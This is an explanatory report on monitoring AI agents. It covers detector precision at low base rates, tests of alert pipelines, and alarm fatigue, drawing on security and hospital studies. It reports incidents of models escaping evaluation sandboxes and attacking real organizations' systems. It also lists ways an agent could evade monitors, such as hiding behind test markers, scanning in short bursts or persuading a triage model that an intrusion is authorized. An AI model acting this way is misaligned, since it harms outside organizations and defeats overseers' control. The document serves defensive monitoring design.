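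The developer can also make the run depend on the monitor. Run 212 might need a new permit every five minutes, which it gets only while the monitor is sending fresh heartbeats. If the monitor or the program that issues permits stops working, the run pauses safely and the researcher who owns it soon asks why, so no further monitor is needed to detect the failure. The weak point is the program that enforces the pause, which the developer has to test by occasionally withholding a permit.

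### Traffic that nobody inspected

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on more than 145 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. Equifax had a device that inspected encrypted traffic for signs of an attack, but the device needed a valid digital certificate to read the traffic. The certificate had expired, so the device let traffic through without inspecting it.

Official reports disagree about how long this lasted. The GAO found that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, which would mean roughly a year without inspection. The House oversight committee put the lapse at 19 months. The attackers were active for 76 days. When Equifax installed a new certificate on 29 July 2017, its staff noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

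A heartbeat from the device would probably have looked normal throughout, because the device was switched on and passing traffic. A daily test could have caught the fault within a day of the expiry, for example by sending a file of invented credit records through the device in encrypted form and checking for an alert. A reminder a month before the expiry date would have taken even less work, but it would have covered only this one cause.

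### Monitoring that was not set up for the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access. But the test machines, which belonged to an outside company called Irregular, were online by mistake. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its old transcripts in July.

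Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, which could suggest that there was no such monitoring. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, drawing on Reuters, reports a later clarification that real-time monitoring had existed, but nobody had configured it for this scenario because of a misunderstanding with the testing partner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

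If the clarification is right, neither a heartbeat nor an always-firing alert would have revealed the fault. The monitor was running, so it could have sent a signed, fresh heartbeat every minute, and the alert would have arrived on schedule. Both checks show that the monitoring software works, but the fault was in what people had told it to look for.

An end-to-end test is the only one of the four kinds of check that could have exposed this. Before an evaluation, Anthropic could have run a small program inside Irregular's environment that tried to fetch a page from a server Anthropic owned. The monitor should report the attempt whether or not it succeeds, so the test has four possible results.

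| Did the program reach the server? | Did an alert arrive? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The sandbox is closed and the monitor works |
| No | No | The sandbox is closed, but the monitor would miss an attempt to get out |
| Yes | Yes | The sandbox is open, and the monitor has caught it |
| Yes | No | The sandbox is open and nobody would know |

The last row describes Anthropic's evaluations, if the clarification is accurate. The test has to run in the partner's environment with the settings of the real evaluation, since a test on Anthropic's own machines could have passed. Someone also has to think of running it, which is less likely when, as here, both companies believe the machines are offline, because people seldom test what they are sure of. A standard list of tests for every evaluation would help, because it doesn't depend on anyone having doubts.

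Anthropic now expects its partners to verify that a sandbox is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. These steps test the sandbox, and partners could test the monitor at the same time by checking that the escape attempt raises an alert.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search of old transcripts missed a set from machines that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave it before attacking a real machine. Repeated failed attempts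 to leave a task would be a good condition for an alert, since they suggest that the evaluation has broken.

### Regular tests and the people who hear them

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adding "automated probers" to its research systems to regularly test whether controls work as intended. It is also adding tripwires based on deception. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate program would use, so any attempt to use it raises an alert.

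A prober should check that the alert fires as well as that the control works. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's connection, apparently without raising an alert. A prober that tested only whether the connection failed would have reported success.

How often to test depends on how fast an incident can develop. With one test a day, a fault that begins just after the test stays hidden for almost 24 hours, far longer than the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's clusters in July. An hourly test would be more useful. Between tests, heartbeats can reveal a dead sensor within minutes, but not a badly configured one.

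The pipeline also needs a way to recognize its own tests, which an agent might exploit. If the detector ignores any connection marked "test", an agent that discovers the marker can use it to hide. It is safer for every step before the recipient to treat tests as real. The recipient's software can keep a secret list of planned tests, each with a single-use value, and ring the phone for any alert that doesn't match.

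Software should check most tests of an alarm, because frequent tests that people hear teach them to ignore it. If a developer has four real alarms a year and rings the engineer's phone with a test every day, 99% of the rings are tests. Helios Airways' pilots had learned to associate the horn with takeoff partly because they tested it before departure. The programmer Stapelberg (2015) described a setup that emails him a test alert every day. Each morning a script searches his mailbox for the past two days' test alerts, so he doesn't have to read them or notice when one is missing. If the script finds fewer than two, something has gone wrong.

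Software can't check whether the phone is loud enough to wake the engineer, so some tests have to make it ring. She could run one herself at the start of each on-call shift. Because she would be expecting the ring, the test wouldn't train her to dismiss unexpected alarms. If the phone stayed silent, she could fix it before she went to bed.

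## False positives when real incidents are rare

Even when every part of the pipeline works, nearly all the alerts will be false if real incidents are rare enough. Suppose a detector catches nearly every incident and wrongly flags only one harmless run in a thousand. When it flags run 212, the engineer can't tell from those rates alone whether the incident is probably real, because that also depends on how often incidents happen.

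### From base rate to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are real incidents, depends on three quantities:

- the base rate b, the share of monitored events that are incidents
- the recall r, the share of incidents that raise an alert
- the false-positive rate f, the share of harmless events that raise an alert

Out of N events, bN are incidents, and rbN of those raise alerts. The other (1 − b)N events are harmless, but f(1 − b)N of them raise alerts too. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' theorem for this case:

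precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and the test finds 99 of them, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher number because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

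### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 20 in a million, or 0.002%. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless records has a precision of about 66%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, its precision is 2%.

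When incidents are rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than raising recall does. With one false alert per 1,000 harmless records, raising recall from 70% to 100% raises precision only from 1.4% to 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth then raises precision to 17%. This is because the formula multiplies the false-positive rate, f, by a number close to 1, but multiplies recall, r, by 0.00002. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on intrusion detection is how well a detector avoids false alarms, rather than how well it recognizes intrusions.

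He compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Detectors that flagged anything unusual had false-positive rates far above one in 100,000. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close, but they detected a much smaller share of new attacks. The detectors date from the 1990s, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a detector still needs a very low false-positive rate when real incidents are rare.

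The argument also assumes that people stop checking alarms carefully when too many are false. Axelsson thought a security officer would tolerate at most about half of the alarms being false, and he considered even that generous. If people could keep checking carefully no matter how many alarms were false, a precision of 2% would only mean paying someone to read about a hundred alerts a day.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when incidents are this rare. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of Axelsson's records correctly.

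### The arithmetic for 141,006 evaluation runs

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. Three in 141,006 is about 0.002%, almost exactly the base rate Axelsson had guessed for his network.

Suppose a developer uses a detector to check about 141,000 runs, three of which contain a real incident. The detector catches all three and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. These rates are invented and don't describe Anthropic's monitors. The detector raises 141 false alerts and three real ones, so its precision is 3/144, or about 2%.

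| False-positive rate | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 18% |
| 0.002% | 3 | about 50% |

The count of three is also an assumption. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization. Counting runs instead of incidents would double the base rate and raise the precision in the 0.1% row to 4%. Reviewers can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's July search missed a fourth.

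According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, finding all four cases required scanning roughly 481 million transcripts. If each transcript counts as one event, the base rate is about one in 120 million, and a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 481,000 false alerts.

Incidents were over 2,000 times as common in the runs Anthropic reviewed in July, in which internet access was possible. This comparison is rough because a run and a transcript may not be the same unit. Still, a developer can raise precision with the same detector by using its most sensitive settings only where an incident is possible.

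### Alerts that are correct but harmless

A detector with no false positives can still raise thousands of unnecessary alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) explains that the three breaches occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find secret data hidden on another machine. A rule that alerts whenever an agent breaks into a machine would fire correctly in many such exercises, but nearly all the alerts would be benign triggers because breaking in was the task. A rule that alerts on connections to machines outside the exercise would be much more useful.

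*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines how practitioners see this problem in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in every 200.

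The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, they learned that most of these alerts were benign triggers. For example, one interviewee's center got a flood of correct alerts about outdated versions of Java, because many companies still use them. Other alerts were actually false. One rule looked for the database command "drop table", which attackers can enter in a website's forms, and it fired whenever a furniture seller sold a product called a drop table.

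The distinction may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts who blame their organization's circumstances for most unnecessary alerts may have few complaints about the detector.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts with the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

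| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

One attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the top row, mostly because the intruder used the captured server to attack other machines. A second attack produced twelve alerts, and a third produced one. That one alert was for someone mining cryptocurrency with an internal account, and it came on a day with 24,921 alerts.

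The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts caused by outside testers working with the center and 2.6 million mostly about failures in the monitor's own logging. Yang and colleagues classified the logging failures as benign because nobody was attacking. An AI developer might disagree, since a monitor that fails to keep records can miss an incident, but the developer would want one alert about the fault rather than millions.

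In both studies, benign triggers are a major cause of unnecessary alerts, but the estimates of their share differ. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews suggest that benign triggers make up most of the total, while Yang and colleagues could confirm only 49%, which they call a lower bound. Much of the gap comes from failed attacks, which are neither false positives nor benign. If the classification is right, only the unknown alerts can include false positives in the strict sense, so these make up at most 24%. These figures come from one research network that is open to users worldwide and constantly scanned, so a company's proportions could be quite different.

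Failed attacks are routine on an open network, but an AI developer still needs an alert when an agent tries and fails to leave its sandbox, as one did at OpenAI on 9 July.

Security teams often lack the records they need to recognize benign triggers. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking but hadn't documented. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described investigating a surge of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told the team about.

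A developer can connect its detectors to a register of authorized tests that lists which machine may scan which network, and when. These exceptions should be narrow, so that an agent can't use them to hide unauthorized activity.

### Incidents that monitors miss

A developer that concentrates on reducing false alerts may pay too little attention to misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

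These were reliability problems, such as slow responses and failed deployments, so the figure doesn't measure how often monitors miss a rogue agent. But some of the reasons monitors missed these problems probably apply to agents as well. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of cloud service, and it was often users who noticed when a model's output was wrong. The 38.3% also only approximates a miss rate, because a person may sometimes have reported a problem just before a monitor would have, and nobody can count the incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

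Security monitoring similarly misses some attacks. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts led the Illinois center's team to seven of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users reported two of the others, and the team learned of the remaining two through other channels, such as a mailing list for network administrators. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate account, which is hard to spot on a network where researchers log in from all over the world. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organizations the models broke into had not detected the activity themselves.

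### Reading and measuring error rates

Published error rates are easy to misread because "false alarm rate" has more than one meaning. Chen, Yan and colleagues give a rate of 11.0% for Microsoft's generative-AI monitors, meaning that 11.0% of the incidents the monitors reported were false, so the precision was 89%. Axelsson uses the phrase for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. A rate of 11% in his sense would produce about 15,500 false alerts in the example of 141,006 runs. AI developers that publish error rates for their agent monitors should say which of the two they mean.

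Developers should also say how much data their reported rates are based on. If a detector raises no false alerts in n harmless runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.002% therefore takes about 150,000 harmless runs with no false alerts.

Recall is harder to measure because there are few real incidents to test on. A detector that catches only 37% of incidents has a 5% chance of catching three out of three, so a perfect score on three incidents is weak evidence of high recall. Developers can stage more incidents, but these will resemble the ones their engineers already have in mind.

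### A cheap filter and a costlier check

Few detectors reach a false-positive rate of 0.002% on their own, but a developer can get closer to that rate by combining two weaker ones. OpenAI's layered monitors work this way.

Suppose a fast filter catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. Of the 141,006 runs, it flags about 2,820 harmless ones and, on average, 2.97 of the three real incidents. Incidents make up 0.1% of the flagged runs, about fifty times their original share. This 0.1% is the filter's precision, and it becomes the base rate for the next check.

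A larger model then reads the full transcript of each flagged run. If it catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless runs, about 14 false alerts and 2.8 real ones remain. This raises precision to 17%, which neither detector could have achieved alone. If the larger model costs a dollar a run, using it only on flagged runs costs about $2,800, compared with $141,000 for using it on every run.

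The combination catches only 94% of incidents, because the larger model never receives what the filter discards. The filter should pass on anything remotely suspicious. OpenAI passes on a random 5% of cleared activity, which is a useful check on a filter that often misses incidents. But if the filter misses only one, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

The calculation assumes that the larger model makes few mistakes on the runs that the filter wrongly flagged. If both react to the same suspicious-looking commands, the larger model might wrongly flag half of those runs too, leaving 1,410 false alerts instead of 14.

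Results from real networks vary widely. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model combines many weak alerts into a few strong ones, and it detected all 592 attacks with two false positives. However, because it works from alerts, it can't detect an attack that raised none.

The Illinois center's automatic blocking handled 45% of alerts. According to Yang and colleagues, that still left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine, and roughly 39% of the blocked alerts were benign triggers. They suggest ranking the remaining alerts by how unusual the combination of alerts on a machine is. All three successful attacks they could test stood out on that measure, but three is too few to show that the ranking works in general.

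Investigating false positives can also reduce their number. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues for analysing them as thoroughly as true positives. If one backup program causes 50 of the developer's 141 false alerts, one change to the rule removes about a third of them.

### Detectors with the same blind spot

A developer that is more worried about misses than false positives can run two detectors and raise an alert if either one fires. If each detector misses 30% of incidents and their misses are independent, both miss only 9% of incidents.

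Now suppose that both detectors miss the same 25% of incidents, and that each independently misses another 5% of all incidents. Adding the second detector then reduces the share of incidents missed only from 30% to about 25.3%, and may nearly double the number of false alerts.

The four attacks that the Illinois center's network alerts missed suggest that such blind spots exist. A second network monitor would probably have missed them too, since the intruders were using valid accounts. The account owners could notice the attacks because they knew which activity was their own.

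Two AI monitors that read the same transcript will both miss any action it leaves out, and most of the transcripts from OpenAI's July incident had gaps. If the monitors are built on the same model, they may also make the same errors of judgement. Pairing a transcript monitor with a network sensor works better because the sensor doesn't depend on the transcript.

Outside parties sometimes detect an incident before the AI developer does. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Help Net Security reports that PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only from its July review.

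A developer can find out whether a second detector is worth having by staging incidents and counting how many both detectors miss, since this number can't be calculated from each detector's recall alone.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Many detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more incidents but causes more false alerts.

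The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let M be the cost of missing an incident and F the cost of a false alert. If the probability of an incident, given the score, is p, then staying silent costs pM on average and raising an alert costs (1 − p)F. An alert is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alert costs $100 in staff time and a miss costs $10,000, the developer should raise an alert whenever p is above about 1%. If a miss costs $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.001%. That is below the base rate in the example, so if human checks were reliable, having someone check every run would be worthwhile even without a detector.

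The table compares three invented settings for one detector, again with 141,006 runs and three incidents. The last three columns give the expected total cost of misses and false alerts.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | False alerts | Precision | Miss costs $10,000 | Miss costs $100,000 | Miss costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.001% | 1 | 56% | $12,000 | $120,000 | $12 million |
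| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 141 | 2% | $17,000 | $44,000 | $3 million |
| Loose | 99% | 2% | 2,820 | 0.1% | $282,000 | $285,000 | $0.6 million |

Each of the three settings is cheapest at one of the three costs of a miss. Reducing false positives is always better if recall stays the same, but a developer usually has to give up some recall to do it. When a miss costs $10 million, the loose setting is cheapest even though 99.9% of its alerts are false. Nobody can put an exact price on an AI agent's escape, but a developer can check which setting is cheapest across the range of costs it considers plausible.

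This calculation's main weakness is that it assumes staff check the last false alert as carefully as the first. If staff reading 2,820 false alerts overlook one in ten of the real incidents among them, the loose setting's expected cost rises from $0.6 million to about $3.6 million, which is more than the medium setting costs with careful readers. Axelsson's demand for high precision is therefore reasonable where many false alarms would make people careless, even if each one is cheap to check.

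A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by using two thresholds. A high score triggers a call to the engineer, while a lower one puts the run in a queue that staff read during the day. The queue works for reviewing old transcripts, where a delay of a few hours rarely matters, but not for monitoring a live agent that could break into another company's systems overnight.

For live agents, more evidence may arrive within minutes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies." For example, if an agent tries one forbidden address, the detector could wait two minutes for a second attempt before ringing the phone. The developer would have to base the wait on how much damage an agent could do in that time. If the agent has already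 logged in to a machine outside its sandbox, the phone should ring at once.

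## Alarm fatigue: why people stop responding

A sensitive detector is useful only if people keep checking its alerts, and often they don't. People have alarm fatigue when they respond to alarms more slowly or less often after being exposed to many that needed no action. This definition leaves the cause open, but medical researchers usually include a cause in theirs. For example, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) write in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* that alarm fatigue occurs when numerous alarms desensitize clinicians. An engineer who ignores an alert may have become desensitized, but she may also have reasonably judged that alerts of this kind are nearly always false, or been busy with another alert.

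### Three explanations

| Explanation | What happens | When response should fall | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of sensitivity | She stops noticing the alarm, as people stop hearing a clock tick | After many alarms, whether true or false | Fewer alarms, rest, a new sound |
| Discounting | She notices the alarm and bets that it is false | When most past alarms were false | Higher precision, or a quick way to check |
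| Lack of time | She would respond but is dealing with something else | When her workload is high, even if every alarm is true | More staff, fewer alerts at once, clear priorities |

A remedy may do very little if it addresses the wrong cause. If the engineer has stopped trusting the alerts, a new ringtone will get her attention for perhaps a week, until she learns that the alerts are as unreliable as before.

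The causes are hard to separate because a bad alarm system typically sends busy people many alarms, most of them false. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a US hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and the federal agency that investigated blamed alarm fatigue. The nurses may have stopped noticing the sound, or they may have heard it, assumed it was false and forgotten it, as people forget most routine events.

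### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Experiments can isolate the effect of alarm reliability on how people respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

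Matching feels like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and she answers a random quarter of them, the share of her decisions that are right is

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625

or 62.5%. Ignoring every alarm would make her right 75% of the time. That would also miss every incident, so if a miss costs much more than a false alarm, she should answer them all. Matching isn't the best choice in either case.

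*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments that help separate the explanations. In the first, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected passing containers. They had five seconds to send each container back or let it through, and they gained two points for a correct decision or lost two for a wrong one. For all five groups of students, the alarm system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, which gave the groups alarm precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and they told each group how reliable its alarms were.

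By the second half of the session, the 10% group was answering only about 16% of its alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of theirs. The averages looked rather like matching, but many students did not follow that pattern individually. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every one.

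Loss of sensitivity can't easily explain this result. The detector's error rates imply that the 10% group received about 42 alarms per 100 containers and the 90% group about 73. The students who ignored the most alarms had therefore heard the fewest, which points to discounting. But the two main blocks lasted only about 13 minutes each, so the experiment can't show how months of alarms affect a nurse or an engineer.

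In the second experiment, another 80 students could look up a container's true condition. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. Students almost never ignored alarms. Even the 10% group checked most of its alarms, and 98% of its decisions about alarms were correct. Because checking took time, students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less completed about 19% fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment.

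A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, which made little difference. A fourth went back to the simpler check but gave the students another task. The 10% group again ignored most of its alarms, while the 30% group still checked most of its alarms. Busy students also trusted silence more. When the container was bad in 7% of silences, the less busy students checked about 40% of silences and the busy ones about 9%.

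So people discount unreliable alarms when they can't check them or are too busy to. A developer could add a link to the alert about run 212 that shows within seconds whether the run has permission to use the internal network, and the on-call engineer shouldn't have a full day's work on top of responding to alerts. The effect will probably be weaker outside the laboratory, because the students' checks always gave the right answer, whereas an agent's transcript can be incomplete or partly false.

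When people can't check whether an alarm is real, and a miss would be much more serious than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond every time. Airline pilots, for example, must follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend. The researchers also suggest alarms that indicate how likely the danger is, which improved people's decisions in a related experiment.

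Real alarms can be frightening in a way that losing two points is not. The psychologist Breznitz, whose experiments appear in *Cry Wolf* (1984), threatened participants with an electric shock. They received three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz tried to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour by changing how much time people had to decide. This distinction is useful for anyone who surveys staff about alarm fatigue, because an engineer may no longer feel alarmed by an alert but still open the log every time.

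### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

False alarms don't always make people stop responding. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar data from five air traffic control facilities to examine 497 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts didn't have more unanswered or late responses to true ones, and their aircraft didn't come too close more often. Controllers had often responded before the alert came.

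The controllers could see the aircraft on radar, so they could check the alarms, as some of the students could. Their alarms were also right 53% of the time, a much higher precision than an AI developer is likely to get when incidents are rare. The study is good evidence that skilled people who can see the situation for themselves can tolerate many false alarms. It provides little evidence about an engineer whose alerts are 98% false and who has no other source of information.

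*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which experts judged 313 of 315 alerts of the same kind to be false. The alerts occurred over 11 months in West African airspace. They came about once a day, so controllers must have had time to respond. If they ignored any, they most likely did so because they distrusted them. The paper also suggests that controllers may start to disregard other alarms that sound the same as an unreliable one.

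When someone doesn't respond to an alert, the alert may have been unnecessary or the person may have alarm fatigue, so estimates of unnecessary alerts need care. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route air traffic control facilities were nuisances, based partly on how long alerts lasted and how often controllers responded. If researchers count an unanswered alert as a nuisance, they can't also use it as evidence of fatigue.

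### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Hospitals have the most detailed measurements of alarm load. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units, with 77 beds, over the 31 days of March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients.

Only 381,560 of those alarms, or 15%, made a sound. The rest were text messages on a screen. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Four specialist nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment, which makes them the medical equivalent of benign triggers.

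The hospital caused some of the noise by changing the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, from the manufacturer's default of a silent message to a beep. Patients who had the condition permanently then set off the alarm repeatedly. Other alarms were false because the software missed heartbeats that were small in some of the electrical signals it received but visible in others.

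Drew and colleagues didn't time the nurses' responses, so all of this measures exposure to alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally expect more alarms to worsen alarm fatigue, but have no agreed way to measure it and lack evidence on exactly how it relates to alarm load.

Lack of time is one reason hospital alarms go unanswered. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, or about four hours of a twelve-hour shift. Nurses often look after several patients at once, and *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that simultaneous alarms force them to choose which to answer. Reducing the number of alarms from patient monitors would solve only part of the problem. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014),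 in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit, 199 of them from other equipment, such as pumps and ventilators.

A hospital that changes its alarm settings can show within days that the ward is quieter, but showing that patients are just as safe takes far longer. Suppose staff miss an emergency in one patient per 1,000, and the new settings would double that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 patients under each group of settings. At 461 patients a month, each half of the trial would last over four years. AI developers have even fewer real incidents to count, so a drop in alert volume is weak evidence that a change was safe.

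### Floods of true alarms

Even a perfectly accurate alarm system can overwhelm people. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A storm had disturbed the plant that morning. One valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up for hours until a pipe broke. Shortly before the explosion, alarms were arriving much faster than the operators could handle them. British investigators concluded that there had been too many alarms and that the system had ranked them poorly.

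Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. It happens because one fault disturbs many measurements, each with its own alarm. If an alarm arrives every 10 seconds and an operator needs 30 seconds for each, then after 10 minutes she has dealt with 20 and another 40 are waiting. An important alarm at the end of that queue will wait 20 minutes, even if every alarm ahead of it is genuine.

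Two industrial guides, EEMUA 191 from a British-based association of equipment users and ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation, set targets for alarm rates. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable during normal operation. ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. Plants need both figures because an average can hide a flood. An operator who gets 120 alarms in one hour and 20 in the rest of the day still averages less than one every ten minutes.

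These rates are probably too high for an AI developer. A plant operator may be able to resolve an alarm by adjusting one valve, but investigating an agent means reading its transcript and checking what it had permission to do. If that takes 20 minutes, an engineer can handle at most 24 alerts in an eight-hour shift. Alarm floods are also likely because developers run many copies of the same agent. If 300 copies discover the same way out of their sandboxes, a rule that checks each sandbox separately will send 300 correct alerts about one incident.

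### Security analysts and their workload

Most of the widely quoted figures for how many alerts a security team gets each day come from surveys by companies that sell security software. These companies benefit when the number looks unmanageable, and respondents may count raw alerts, grouped alerts or only the alerts that someone opens. Measurements from a single known network are safer to use. At the supercomputing center in Illinois, over 1,500 alerts a day remained for each team member after automatic blocking. Reading each one for a minute would take more than 25 hours a day, so lack of time alone would be enough to explain unread alerts.

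Analysts may also misunderstand the alerts they do read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center six cases, using real alarms from the center's own systems. The analysts correctly decided whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the cases well.

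One case was a scheduled scan by the organization's own security scanner. It was trivial for analysts who looked up the machine in the company's equipment list, but seemed worth investigating to those who didn't. Some analysts complained that the exercise lacked information, even though they had all the necessary tools. This fits the laboratory finding that a check must be quick as well as available.

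Twelve people at one center are too few to generalize from, and the researchers don't try to. Still, the weak explanations matter for alarm fatigue, because an analyst who closes a harmless alert for the wrong reason may later use the same reason to close a real alert that looks similar.

### Remedies and what they can hide

Every method of reducing alerts can also hide an incident. The examples in the last column are invented.

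| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Incident it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | Discounting | An agent probes the firewall for a week after staff delete the alert for refused connections |
| Group related alerts | Lack of time | An agent logs in to a machine, and the alert disappears into a group called "network scan, 340 attempts" |
| Delay an alert to see if the condition lasts | Discounting | An agent scans in 90-second bursts, and the rule requires two minutes |
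| Route alerts to specialists | Discounting, lack of time | The security team gets the scan, the alignment team gets a strange transcript, and nobody connects them |
| Rotate staff | Loss of sensitivity | An agent copies a model over three shifts, and each engineer sees a third of the traffic |
| Let an AI model triage alerts | Lack of time | An agent convinces the model that its intrusion is an authorized test |

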